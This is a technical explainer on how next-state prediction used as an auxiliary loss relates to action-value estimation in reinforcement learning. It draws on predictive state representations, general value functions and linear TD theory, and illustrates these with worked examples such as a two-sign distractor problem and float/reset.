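# Next-state prediction as an auxiliary task and its link to action-value estimation in reinforcement learning

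## Action values, learned representations and auxiliary losses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. When the agent's input is complex, such as the pixels of a video game, a neural network first turns each observation into a short vector of features. Further layers then use those features to estimate how much reward each available action will lead to. Many agents also train the layers that produce the features to predict their own output one time step later. This is an auxiliary task, meaning that designers add it for its effect on the features and the agent does not need its predictions to choose actions.

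Next-state prediction is usually added to give the agent more to learn from. Rewards in many problems are rare, late or noisy, so most of the agent's experience carries little information about which actions are good, while every step supplies a next state to predict. The idea of training on extra tasks is older than deep reinforcement learning. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, traces it to Suddarth and Kergosien, who in 1990 added extra tasks to a very small neural network and called them "hints". They argued that a hint helps only if it has a special relationship to the main function the network is being trained to learn. It is not obvious what that relationship is for next-state prediction, or why features that predict the next features should also be good for estimating reward.

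### States, rewards and values

The standard formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the environment got there. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

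What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a three-cell corridor where an agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom exit. With γ = 0, only the final step has any value. With γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so in the middle cell moving up has the same value as moving down. With γ = 0.9, the values of moving down are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as the agent nears the exit, and an agent that moves toward higher values takes the shortest way out.

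The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the first action too. Action values are convenient because an agent can pick the action with the highest value without needing a model of the environment.

Both kinds of value satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

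V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

For action values under the optimal policy, the equation becomes Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over the next action a′. If the problem has finitely many states and the policy is fixed, the Bellman equation is v = r + γTv, where v is the vector of state values, r is the vector of expected rewards and T is the matrix of transition probabilities. Its solution is v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The value function therefore depends on the environment's dynamics only through T, which gives the probabilities of the next state.

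### Two signs, one of them a distractor

In a small example of the formula, a state consists of two independent signs, m and n, each either +1 or −1. At each step, m keeps its sign with probability 0.8 and n with probability 0.95. The reward is m and the discount is 0.9. Every action has the same effect, so the action value equals the state value. The sign n is a distractor because it changes over time but does not affect the reward.

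There are four states. From (+, +) the next state is (+, +) with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, (+, −) with probability 0.04, (−, +) with probability 0.19 and (−, −) with probability 0.01. These four numbers are the top row of T, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

Any function of the state can be written as a list of four numbers, one per state, and multiplying that list by T gives the function's expected value one step later. The eigenvectors of T are the functions that this multiplication only scales, each by a constant called its eigenvalue. The sign m is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.6, because its expected next value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when m is +1 and −0.6 when m is −1. The same arithmetic gives an eigenvalue of 0.9 for the other sign, n. Because the two signs move independently, their product mn is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A constant function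 doesn't change, so its eigenvalue is 1.

| Function | (+, +) | (+, −) | (−, +) | (−, −) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| m | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| mn | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.54 |

Every function on the four states is a weighted sum of these four, and the eigenvalue measures how well each of them persists. The value function now takes one line. The expected reward k steps ahead is 0.6ᵏm, and discounting multiplies it by 0.9ᵏ, so

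V = m(1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = m/0.46 ≈ 2.17m.

(The 0.54 in this sum is the discount times the eigenvalue of m. It equals the eigenvalue of mn only because the discount happens to equal the eigenvalue of n.)

An agent therefore needs to know only m to estimate value, and knowing n alone doesn't help. Yet n is the easier sign to predict. The best guess at the next n has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, against 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for m. This is a difficult case for any claim that prediction helps value estimation, because the more predictable sign is irrelevant to value.

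### Learning values from samples

An agent rarely knows T. It has only its own transitions, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses each transition to push the estimate for the present state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here η is a small step size and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. Suppose all estimates in the two-sign problem start at zero, η is 0.1 and the state is (+, +). The reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 0, and the estimate for (+, +) rises to 0.1. If all four estimates are instead repeatedly replaced at once by their expected targets, they equal m after the first pass, then 1.54m, 1.83m and 1.99m, and approach 2.17m. Each pass carries information about reward one step further back in time.

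The target in this update contains the agent's own current estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping. The update changes V(s) but treats the target as a constant, even though both come from the same estimates. Murphy points out that the update is therefore not gradient descent on any fixed objective. TD learning still converges to the correct values under mild conditions when each state has its own table entry, but it can diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

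Q-learning applies the same idea to action values and aims directly at the best policy:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Q-learning can use transitions that an older or more exploratory policy collected, because its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whatever the agent did next. The deep Q-network (DQN), which became famous in 2015 for outplaying people at a number of Atari games, replaced the table of action values with a neural network. It stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate.

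This combination of a function approximator, bootstrapping and data from another policy can be unstable. In a well-known counterexample by Baird, with seven states and no rewards, the true values are all zero and the approximator can represent them exactly, yet the weights grow without limit. To reduce the instability, DQN computes its targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the network that it updates only from time to time. Other agents maintain the copy as a moving average, shifting its weights about 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current network's weights at each step. Both methods make the targets change more slowly than the estimates trained on them.

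### One encoder and two heads

A deep agent's network can be divided into an encoder and one or more heads. The encoder φ turns an observation o into a feature vector z = φ(o), called the latent. A value head takes the latent and outputs an action value for each action. To add an auxiliary task, the designer attaches a prediction head to the same latent.

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, built agents of this kind for a maze that the agent sees as a 15 by 15 colour image. In the smaller version of their network, the encoder uses two convolutional layers and a linear layer to compress the image's 675 numbers to 32 features. The value head has two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers made the auxiliary head simpler than the value head so that its predictions would depend as much as possible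 on the encoder. A powerful head could predict well from poor features, and the auxiliary loss would then do little to improve the encoder.

Training minimises one number, the joint objective:

L = L_value + λ L_aux

For a DQN-style agent with next-latent prediction, the two parts for a single transition are

L_value = (r + γ max Q̄(o′, a′) − Q(φ(o), a))²

L_aux = ‖P(φ(o), a) − sg(φ(o′))‖²

where Q̄ is the target network, with its own frozen encoder, P is the prediction head, and sg marks a stop-gradient. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, how the loss would change with that weight, and moves the weight downhill. The value head's weights appear only in L_value, so only the value loss changes them. The prediction head's weights appear only in L_aux. The encoder's weights appear in both, and the encoder receives the sum of the two gradients, with λ setting the exchange rate. This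 sum is the only channel through which prediction can affect the action values.

A stop-gradient leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes the training software treat it as a constant. Without one on φ(o′), the encoder could lower the auxiliary loss either by putting information that predicts the next latent into the present one, or by making the next latent easier to predict. The stop-gradient keeps the loss from directly training the encoder to do the second. The target still changes, because the same encoder recomputes φ(o′) after every update. Some agents therefore take the target from a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly, as DQN does for values. A stop-gradient could also go between the encoder and the prediction head, but the auxiliary loss would then train only the head and would not help the encoder learn better features.

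Choosing λ is largely trial and error. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.001 for next-latent prediction, 0.0001 for reconstructing the input image and 1 for predicting the reward. The losses have different units, so these values do not rank the tasks by importance. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) write the objective more generally, with a weighted sum of several auxiliary losses, and list the need to tune the weights as a drawback. A more serious drawback they list is that auxiliary tasks are not generally guaranteed to help the main one. RBC Borealis describes a partial safeguard by Du and colleagues, which compares the directions of the two gradients during training and drops the auxiliary gradient whenever it points against the main one. This can detect a direct conflict at one moment of training, but not whether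 features that are harmless now will be useful later.

Auxiliary prediction also differs from planning with a learned model. A planning agent runs its model forward to compare courses of action before choosing one. Removing a purely auxiliary prediction head after training would not change the agent's behavior.

### What the prediction head can predict

Several targets are commonly used, and they place different requirements on the encoder. The table gives each target's expected value in the two-sign problem for an agent that observes the pair (m, n) directly.

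| Target | Expected value in the two-sign problem |
|---|---|
| Next observation | (0.6m, 0.9n), whatever the encoder does |
| Next latent | 0.6m if the latent is m; 0.9n if the latent is n |
| Latent five steps on | 0.08m if the latent is m; 0.59n if the latent is n |
| Reward | m |
| Discounted sum of present and future features | 2.17m if the feature is m; 5.26n if the feature is n |

Predicting the next observation gives a target that the encoder cannot influence, but it trains the features to predict everything visible. Murphy explains that a model of limited capacity may use that capacity for the background of an image and miss small moving objects that matter for control, because predicting the background reduces the squared error more. The two-sign problem shows the same fault. If the latent can hold only one of the two signs, the total error in predicting the next pair is 1.19 when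 it keeps n and 1.64 when it keeps m, so training on observation prediction keeps the distractor, n. Echchahed and Castro note that reconstructing the present observation, a related task, has the same difficulty when irrelevant detail fills most of the image.

Reward prediction can have the opposite problem and capture too little information. In the example, it selects m and ignores n, as desired. But when almost every reward is zero, the head can be right nearly all the time by outputting zero, so the encoder learns little. Reward prediction also misses features that matter only later, such as a key that will open a door in twenty steps.

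Next-latent prediction lies between these two. The encoder need not preserve every pixel, and there is a target at every step whether or not a reward arrives. The squared-error version predicts the expected next latent, which for m is 0.6m. A stricter version predicts the whole distribution, which for m is an 80 per cent chance of the same sign and a 20 per cent chance of the opposite one. Predicting the latent several steps ahead favours features that last. After five steps m is almost unpredictable, while n is still fairly predictable. Successor features, which are discounted sums of features, extend the horizon indefinitely and have the same form as a value function, with a feature in place of the reward.

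Latent targets differ from other targets because the encoder produces them. A latent equal to n has a prediction error of 0.19, a latent equal to m has an error of 0.64, and a latent that is the same in every state has an error of zero. The constant latent is an example of collapse, a failure in which the encoder maps different states to the same latent, or uses fewer dimensions than it has, so that prediction becomes easy and uninformative.

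Researchers differ on how far the value loss protects against collapse. Wang and colleagues state that training jointly with the main task prevents it. Their agents are weak evidence for this because their next-latent loss was contrastive. Besides favoring a small error on the true next state, it favored a large error on other states, which by itself discourages a constant latent. Echchahed and Castro warn that a latent prediction model without a grounding objective, such as reward prediction, can still collapse, especially when distractions make the signal from the value estimate noisy.

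## Describing a state by predictions of what follows it

An encoder cannot make observations easier to predict, as it can with latents. Well before deep reinforcement learning, several researchers proposed using predictions of observations as the agent's entire description of its situation. In 2001, *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh) introduced the predictive state representation (PSR), the first version of this idea to cover both random outcomes and actions. The theory of PSRs lets us write out the argument from prediction to value and check each premise separately.

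PSRs address problems in which the present observation does not reveal the state. The usual model of such a problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), assumes a set of hidden states. The agent keeps a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state, and updates it after every action and observation. This works well if the agent already has the right model, but learning the model is harder because the data don't record the hidden states. The main alternative uses the last k actions and observations as the state, which is easy to learn from but loses anything older than k steps. An agent updates a PSR at every step, as it would a belief state, but each number in the PSR is the probability of an outcome that the agent could test by acting and observing.

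### Tests, histories and the float/reset problem

A test is a sequence of actions and observations that might come next, such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. It succeeds if the agent takes those actions and sees those observations in that order. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The prediction for a test t is the probability that it succeeds if the agent carries out its actions:

p(t | h) = Pr(o₁, o₂, … | h, a₁, a₂, …)

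Littman and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called float/reset, which has five hidden states in a row and two actions. The float action, f, moves the system one state left or right with equal probability, but the system stays put if the move would take it off the end of the row. The reset action, r, moves the system to the rightmost state. The observation is 0 after every action except a reset from the rightmost state, which gives 1. The agent therefore learns nothing from the observation after a float, and it is uncertain only about whether a reset would produce a 1.

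Immediately after a reset, the test r1 (reset and see 1) has probability 1. One float lowers this to 0.5, the probability that the system is still in the rightmost state. A second float does not change it, because the system is as likely to leave the rightmost state as to return to it. The prediction is 0.375 after three or four floats and 0.3125 after five or six, and it approaches 0.2 as the five states become equally likely. No window of fixed length can reproduce these predictions, because a window that contains only floats does not show how many came before it.

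Singh, James and Rudary, in *Predictive State Representations* (2004), arranged all such predictions in a system-dynamics matrix, with a row for every history and a column for every test. The matrix is infinite in both directions. Here is a corner of it for float/reset:

| History since the last reset | r1 | f0r1 | f0f0r1 | f0f0f0r1 | f0f0f0f0r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
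| f0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| f0f0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| f0f0f0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.2734 |

### Core tests and the linear update

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of columns it has such that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the system-dynamics matrix has rank k, then some k columns generate all the rest, and the tests that head those columns are called core tests. The state in a linear PSR is the list of their predictions, p(Q | h). For any other test there is a fixed list of weights mₜ, the same for every history, such that

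p(t | h) = p(Q | h)ᵀ mₜ

The main theorem of the 2001 paper is that a linear PSR needs no more core tests than the smallest POMDP of the same system has hidden states. The matrix makes the reason easy to see. In a POMDP with k hidden states, the probability of a test after history h is

p(t | h) = b₁(h) p(t | s₁) + … + bₖ(h) p(t | sₖ)

where bᵢ(h) is the probability of being in hidden state sᵢ. The infinite matrix is therefore the product of a matrix with k columns, which lists the belief state after every history, and a matrix with k rows, which lists every test's chance of success from every hidden state. Such a product cannot have a rank above k. The rank can be lower, for instance when no test distinguishes two of the hidden states. The converse of the theorem fails: Singh and colleagues cite a system of rank 3 that no finite hidden-state model can reproduce. PSRs can describe it because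 their weights may be negative, whereas the parameters of a POMDP are probabilities.

After action a and observation o, the agent computes the new prediction for each core test q from two old ones:

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

Both terms on the right are probabilities of tests, so both are weighted sums of the current core predictions. In float/reset the five tests in the table can serve as core tests. A reset returns the predictions to the first row of the table. A float moves each prediction one place to the left, and a new fifth entry comes from

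0.0625 p(r1) − 0.0625 p(f0r1) − 0.75 p(f0f0r1) + 0.75 p(f0f0f0r1) + p(f0f0f0f0r1)

Starting from the first row, this gives 0.0625 − 0.03125 − 0.375 + 0.28125 + 0.375 = 0.3125, as it should.

The division makes the update nonlinear, but averaging over the possible next states, each weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to it, cancels the denominator. For a given action, the expected next list of predictions in a linear PSR can therefore be predicted exactly, as a linear function of the present list.

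An agent needs fewer predictions if it can combine them nonlinearly. In float/reset, the predictions for r1 and f0r1 together determine how far the series has run, because no pair of successive values occurs twice. Singh and colleagues also describe a rotating register of k bits, only one of which is visible. A linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core tests for this register, while a nonlinear PSR needs k + 1. The number of features an agent needs therefore depends on what the layers above them can compute.

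Exact predictions are infeasible in large problems. *Approximate Predictive State Representations* (Wolfe, James and Singh, 2008) showed that an agent can recursively update approximate predictions without the error growing indefinitely. The expected error stays below a fixed bound if the update itself is correct, compressing the state adds only a limited error at each step, and the hidden process is random enough for the effect of old errors to fade.

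### From predictions to values

The argument that a PSR is sufficient for estimating value has three premises:

1. The core predictions fix the probability of every test, and so of every future sequence of observations under every sequence of actions.
2. The rewards are among the things predicted, or follow from them.
3. The policy chooses actions using only the current predictions and what the agent observes from now on.

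A value is an average of discounted rewards over possible futures. If two histories have the same core predictions, they have the same possible futures with the same probabilities (premises 1 and 3) and the same rewards in each (premise 2). They therefore have the same value, so value is a function of the core predictions.

James, Singh and Littman, in *Planning with Predictive State Representations* (2004), proved a stronger result for plans of finite length. They secured the second premise by making the reward part of each observation. The expected immediate reward for an action is then a weighted sum of the core predictions, with some list of weights nₐ. A plan consists of a first action a and, for each observation o that might follow, a shorter plan. If the value of each shorter plan is linear in the predictions, with weights wₒ, the value of the whole plan is

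V(h) = p(Q | h)ᵀ (nₐ + γ Σₒ Mₐₒ wₒ)

where the matrix Mₐₒ holds the weights for updating the core predictions. The division in the update cancels here too, so linearity passes from short plans to long ones. The best achievable value is the highest of these linear functions at each point, which makes it piecewise linear.

In float/reset, suppose the reward equals the observation and γ is 0.9. The value of resetting at every step is p(r1 | h) + 9, since every reset after the first earns 1. The value of floating twice and then resetting at every step is 0.81(p(f0f0r1 | h) + 9). The constant 9 is also a weighted sum of core predictions, because p(r1) − 12 p(f0f0r1) + 16 p(f0f0f0f0r1) equals 1 in every row of the table.

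The argument shows that the predictions are sufficient to determine value, but many of them may be unnecessary. In the two-sign problem, value depends only on m, yet a linear PSR needs four core tests because it must also predict the distractor n and its combinations with m. The argument doesn't show which predictions an agent should keep if it can make only some of them.

### When observations leave out the reward

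The second premise fails when something affects reward but not observations. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, give an extreme case in which every state produces the same observation. Every test that can succeed then has probability 1, so the predictions never change and no function of them can track a reward that does. They also show that, in the linear case, a PSR can represent a reward function exactly when, for each action, a single weighted sum of the core tests' success probabilities gives the reward in every hidden state. This condition always holds when the PSR has as many core tests as hidden states, so it can fail only when the PSR has the compactness that makes PSRs attractive.

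In the load/unload problem, a PSR loses information needed to predict reward. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells and receives a reward of 1 for loading at one end when it is empty and 1 for unloading at the other end when it is full. It observes whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it carries a load. The problem has ten hidden states but only five core tests, because whether the agent is loaded has no effect on any future observation. The PSR therefore merges the loaded and empty states in each cell. A belief state would keep them separate, because the agent's history shows which end it visited last. The closest linear approximation of the reward gives 0.5 at either end, loaded or not. The best policy under this approximation is to go to one end and stay there, but the real task requires the agent to go back and forth.

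Baisero and Amato checked 63 problems, most of them from a standard collection, and found that eight violate the condition. In all eight, the worst error was at least half the size of the largest reward. They could compute converged policies for six of the eight, and in five of those, planning with the approximate reward gave a worse policy than planning with the true reward. On load/unload, the approximate-reward policy earned an average return of 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for random actions.

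James and colleagues' method of including the reward in the observation would avoid the error, but Baisero and Amato object that it changes the problem. The agent could use rewards to infer the hidden state, and rewards may be available in training but not afterwards. Their alternative, the reward-predictive state representation, predicts rewards without requiring the agent to observe them while acting. It replaces tests with "intents", each a test q followed by one more action z. The prediction for an intent is the probability of the test multiplied by the reward expected from the final action:

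r(qz | h) = p(q | h) R(hq, z)

An extra, imaginary action always has reward 1, so intents ending in it give ordinary test probabilities. The same rank argument applies, and the number of core intents never exceeds the number of hidden states. In the experiments, the reward errors were zero and planning recovered the optimal policies. The 63 problems were small and their models were known, so the results show what the predictions can represent but not how to learn them from data.

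### Do predictive features generalise?

Values can always be computed from a sufficient set of predictions, but an agent also benefits if what it learns in one situation carries over to others. In *Using Predictive Representations to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Rafols, Ring and colleagues (2005) tested whether describing situations by predictions helps with this. They hypothesized that situations with similar futures call for similar actions.

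The experiment used a simulated office floor with 1,696 states, each a position and orientation. The agent could turn left, turn right or advance, and it observed one bit indicating whether a wall was directly ahead. It started in one of six rooms and had to reach a goal 42.2 steps away on average. The researchers grouped states into classes that gave identical results on every test of up to n actions, and the agent received only the class number of its current state. It learned a table of action values with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next. Other agents received the true state, the last k steps of history or randomly formed classes.

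| Description given to the agent | Distinct cases |
|---|---|
| True state | 1,696 |
| Predictive classes, n = 3 | 185 |
| Predictive classes, n = 4 | 308 |
| Predictive classes, n = 6 | 497 |
| History, k = 3 | 205 |
| History, k = 6 | 10,660 |

Over 10,000 runs of 1,000 episodes each, agents with predictive classes for n = 4, 5 and 6 learned faster than agents that received the true state, and they ended close to the optimum. Agents with n = 3 learned no faster. The history-based agents learned more slowly than all the others. A history window splits one state into several cases, since an agent can reach it by several paths, while a predictive class can group several states that have the same future.

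Merging states on any basis reduces the number of cases to learn, so the random classes are an important control. When Rafols and colleagues merged states at random, reducing the number of cases by only 10 per cent, more than 80 per cent of the agents made no progress. No agent with predictive classes failed this way, so the improvement depended on which states shared a class.

The researchers supplied correct classes in advance, so the experiment leaves out the training needed to learn predictions and the errors that would result. It also covers only one deterministic environment, with a convenient goal. Rafols and colleagues note that in a corridor shaped like a symmetrical cross, the same one-bit agent cannot tell the four arms apart. Treating the arms alike speeds up learning if the goal is in the centre, but it prevents the agent from locating a goal halfway along one arm. They suggest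 adding reward to the predictions, an idea similar to Baisero and Amato's later repair.

### General value functions

A test specifies a fixed sequence of actions, so it is poorly suited to predicting how long a robot can drive forward before it hits something. Sutton and Tanner's *TD Networks* took a step towards more flexible predictions by letting one prediction be the target for another. In float/reset, the prediction for f0r1 is the expected prediction for r1 after one float, so an agent could use TD learning to learn the first from the second without performing the reset.

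Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, went further and gave predictions the form of a value function. A general value function (GVF) has four ingredients: a policy π to follow, a signal r to add up, a function γ(s) that gives the probability of continuing on arrival in state s, and a final payment z. Its value is the expected total

r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)

if the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows π until the prediction terminates at time T. With the real reward as r, a constant γ and no final payment, this is the ordinary action value. Other choices express other questions. To predict the time to a collision, the researchers used a policy that always drives forward, a signal of 1 per step and a termination rule that ends the count when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold.

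Horde is an architecture in which many such predictions are learned at once from one stream of experience. Each has its own learner, called a demon. Most demons make predictions about policies that the robot is not following, so the method relies on versions of TD learning that remain stable with data from another policy. In one experiment, a wheeled robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned a policy to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight policies became nearly optimal. Learning one such policy while following it took about 25,000 steps. Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops.

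Schaul and Ring, in *Better Generalization with Forecasts* (2013), compared GVFs with PSR tests as inputs to a linear value estimate, in two simulated corridor worlds where the agent again saw a single bit. Each GVF measured how readily the agent could reach some set of states under the best policy for getting there. In a cross-shaped world whose arms differed only at one far end, 80 GVF features were enough to solve the task, but 120 PSR tests were not. The tests used short action sequences, which cannot reach the distinguishing feature from near the centre, whereas a GVF's policy can run until it gets there. In the larger world, the GVF features still gave good value estimates when the researchers left half the states out of the fitting data. They computed all the features from a complete model, so their comparison, like that of Rafols and colleagues, tested what the features can represent,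 not whether an agent could learn them.

### Predictions as the state, and predictions that shape the state

Researchers who work on PSRs claim that predictions can be the state, which the agent feeds directly into its value estimate. Researchers who use auxiliary losses claim that training a network to make predictions improves a latent that the value estimate also uses. The basic form of Horde relies on neither claim, since its demons learn from features that the designers fixed beforehand. Later agents used value functions as auxiliary tasks to train the encoder.

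The PSR argument supports the auxiliary-loss claim only under demanding conditions. If a prediction head could compute the probability of every test from the latent, the latent would contain all the information in a PSR, and value would be a function of the latent whenever the reward premise held. But real auxiliary losses usually cover only one or a few steps, and training leaves some error. The value head might also be unable to use the information in the form the encoder stores it. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) reports experiments in which training on prediction alone sometimes produces a representation of the environment's underlying structure, and longer horizons can make it more accurate.

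Some systems combine the two approaches by training a predictor and then using its internal features as part of the state. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) does this for tasks in which reward depends on the stage the agent has reached, which an automaton tracks. The predictor estimates the probability of completing the task. Its features are enough to replace the automaton's state if, in every environment state, different stages have different probabilities of success under the policy used for prediction. The PSR fails on load/unload because a similar condition does not hold there, since the loaded and empty states differ in reward but not in anything the PSR predicts.

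Next-latent prediction departs further from PSRs because its target is a latent instead of an observation, but a more general result still applies. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) defines an information state as any summary of history that, together with the action, determines both the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's own next value. Any such summary supports an exact Bellman equation, even if it cannot predict every observation. In the two-sign problem, m alone qualifies, so the agent can drop the distractor that a PSR would have to keep. The sign n and a constant latent each determine the probabilities of their own next value but not the expected reward. Next-latent prediction trains the encoder towards a latent that predicts its own next value, and with a squared-error loss it targets only the expected next value. Information about reward has to come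 from another part of the objective.

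## Why predicting the next features bears on value estimates: the linear case

If the value head is linear, its estimate is a weighted sum of the features, and we can calculate exactly how errors in predicting the next features and the reward produce errors in the value estimate. *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) does this for a fixed policy and a fixed set of features. Many deep agents' networks end in a linear layer, and *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Parr and colleagues, 2016) suggests treating everything before that layer as an encoder that supplies the features.

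### TD learning solves a model

Let Φ be a matrix with one row for each state and one column for each feature. The value estimate for all states is then Φw, where w is a list of weights. TD learning changes each weight in proportion to the TD error multiplied by that weight's feature. If all states are equally common, the changes average out to zero when

Φᵀ(r + γTΦw − Φw) = 0

and solving for w gives the linear TD solution:

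w = (ΦᵀΦ − γΦᵀTΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr

Another way to get a value estimate is to start with prediction. The expected next features are the rows of TΦ. Fit them by least squares as a linear function of the present features, and fit the reward in the same way:

F = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀTΦ

b = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr

The predicted next features are ΦF and the predicted reward is Φb. Now treat this approximate model as if it were the real environment and solve its Bellman equation exactly. The equation is Φw = Φb + γΦFw, so

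w = b + γFw = (I − γF)⁻¹b

Theorem 3.1 of the paper is that the two lists of weights are identical. To prove it, multiply w = b + γFw by ΦᵀΦ. The result is ΦᵀΦw = Φᵀr + γΦᵀTΦw, which rearranges to the TD solution. TD learning never computes F, yet it arrives at the exact value function of the best linear model of the next features and the reward. (The theorem also holds when some states are more common than others, if both fits give them the same extra weight.)

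In the two-sign problem, suppose the only feature is m. Its expected next value is 0.6m and the reward is m, so F = 0.6 and b = 1. The weight is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 1/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 2.17, which is correct.

The theorem implies that if the encoder is frozen, adding a linear head that predicts the next features cannot improve the value estimate. The head will learn F, but the TD solution already takes F into account. This is also true of finite data. The proof still holds if observed next features replace the expected ones in both calculations, so a model fitted to a batch of transitions gives the same weights as the TD solution for that batch. Using the model for planning doesn't change the end result either. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) proved that TD learning on transitions generated by a linear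 model converges to the same solution.

With fixed features and a linear value head, the training signal from next-state prediction is therefore redundant. An auxiliary loss can improve the solution only by changing the features.

### Two sources of error

To see which changes would help, we need a measure of how wrong an estimate is. The Bellman error is the amount by which an estimate v̂ fails to satisfy the Bellman equation in each state:

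BE = r + γTv̂ − v̂

The Bellman error is zero everywhere only if the value estimate is exact. The largest error in the value estimate is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ.

The linear model can be wrong about the reward or about the next features:

Δ_R = r − Φb

Δ_Φ = TΦ − ΦF

Theorem 4.1 states that the Bellman error of the TD solution is

BE = Δ_R + γΔ_Φw

Substituting Φb + Δ_R for r and ΦF + Δ_Φ for TΦ in the definition of the Bellman error gives the two error terms plus Φ(b + γFw − w), and the bracket is zero by Theorem 3.1. This result is the most direct link between next-feature prediction and value. The error in predicting a feature contributes to the Bellman error in proportion to the weight that the value estimate places on that feature.

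The single feature m + n shows both terms at work. It equals 2 in state (+, +), −2 in (−, −) and 0 in the other two states. Its expected next value is 0.6m + 0.9n, and the closest multiple of m + n is 0.75(m + n), so F = 0.75. The closest multiple to the reward m is 0.5(m + n), so b = 0.5. The weight is therefore

w = 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.5/0.325 ≈ 1.538

The reward error is m − 0.5(m + n) = 0.5(m − n). The feature error is 0.6m + 0.9n − 0.75(m + n) = −0.15(m − n), and multiplying it by the discount and the weight gives −0.208(m − n). Adding the two,

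BE = 0.5(m − n) − 0.208(m − n) = 0.292(m − n)

So the errors partly offset each other here, but the resulting estimate, 1.538(m + n), is still poor. The true value is 2.17 in both (+, −) and (+, +), while the estimate is 0 in the first state and 3.08 in the second. The Bellman error in (+, +) is zero despite the overestimate, because the estimate is consistent with the estimates for the states that follow, which are equally wrong.

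A network trained on next-latent prediction minimises a squared error that includes both Δ_Φ and the randomness of the next state, which no predictor can remove. For the feature m, Δ_Φ is zero, so the mean squared error of 0.64 comes entirely from this randomness. If we rescale m + n to have the same average square as m, its prediction error is only 0.44, because n is so persistent, and about 0.02 of that comes from Δ_Φ. The mixed feature therefore has a lower prediction loss than m, even though, of the two, only m gives exact values.

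### Features that predict their own next values

If Δ_Φ is zero, then TΦ = ΦF, meaning that every feature's expected next value is an exact weighted sum of the current features. The weighted sums of these features form an invariant subspace, because applying T to any of them gives another such sum.

Any set of eigenvectors of T has this property. In the two-sign problem, any subset of the four functions constant, n, m and mn spans an invariant subspace. A set can have the property even when its individual members do not. The feature m + n fails on its own, but the pair m + n and m − n spans the same functions as m and n, so each member's expected next value is a weighted sum of the two. The core predictions of a linear PSR also have the property, because for any given action their expected next values are linear in their present ones.

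Theorem 5.5 describes the value estimate that invariant features produce. With Δ_Φ = 0, the model's Bellman equation becomes Φw = Φb + γTΦw, which contains the real transition matrix. Solving it gives

Φw = (I − γT)⁻¹Φb

This is the exact value function of the real environment for a slightly different reward, the closest one that the features can express. Estimating long-term value therefore reduces to fitting the immediate reward, and a perfect fit gives an exact value estimate.

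If the features fit the reward badly, predicting them perfectly does not help. The pair {constant, n} predicts its own next values exactly, and F has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9. But neither feature is correlated with the reward m, so b is zero, both weights are zero and the value estimate is zero in every state.

| Features | Value estimate | Reward error | Discounted feature error times weights | Bellman error |
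|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 2.17m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m + n | 1.54(m + n) | 0.5(m − n) | −0.208(m − n) | 0.292(m − n) |
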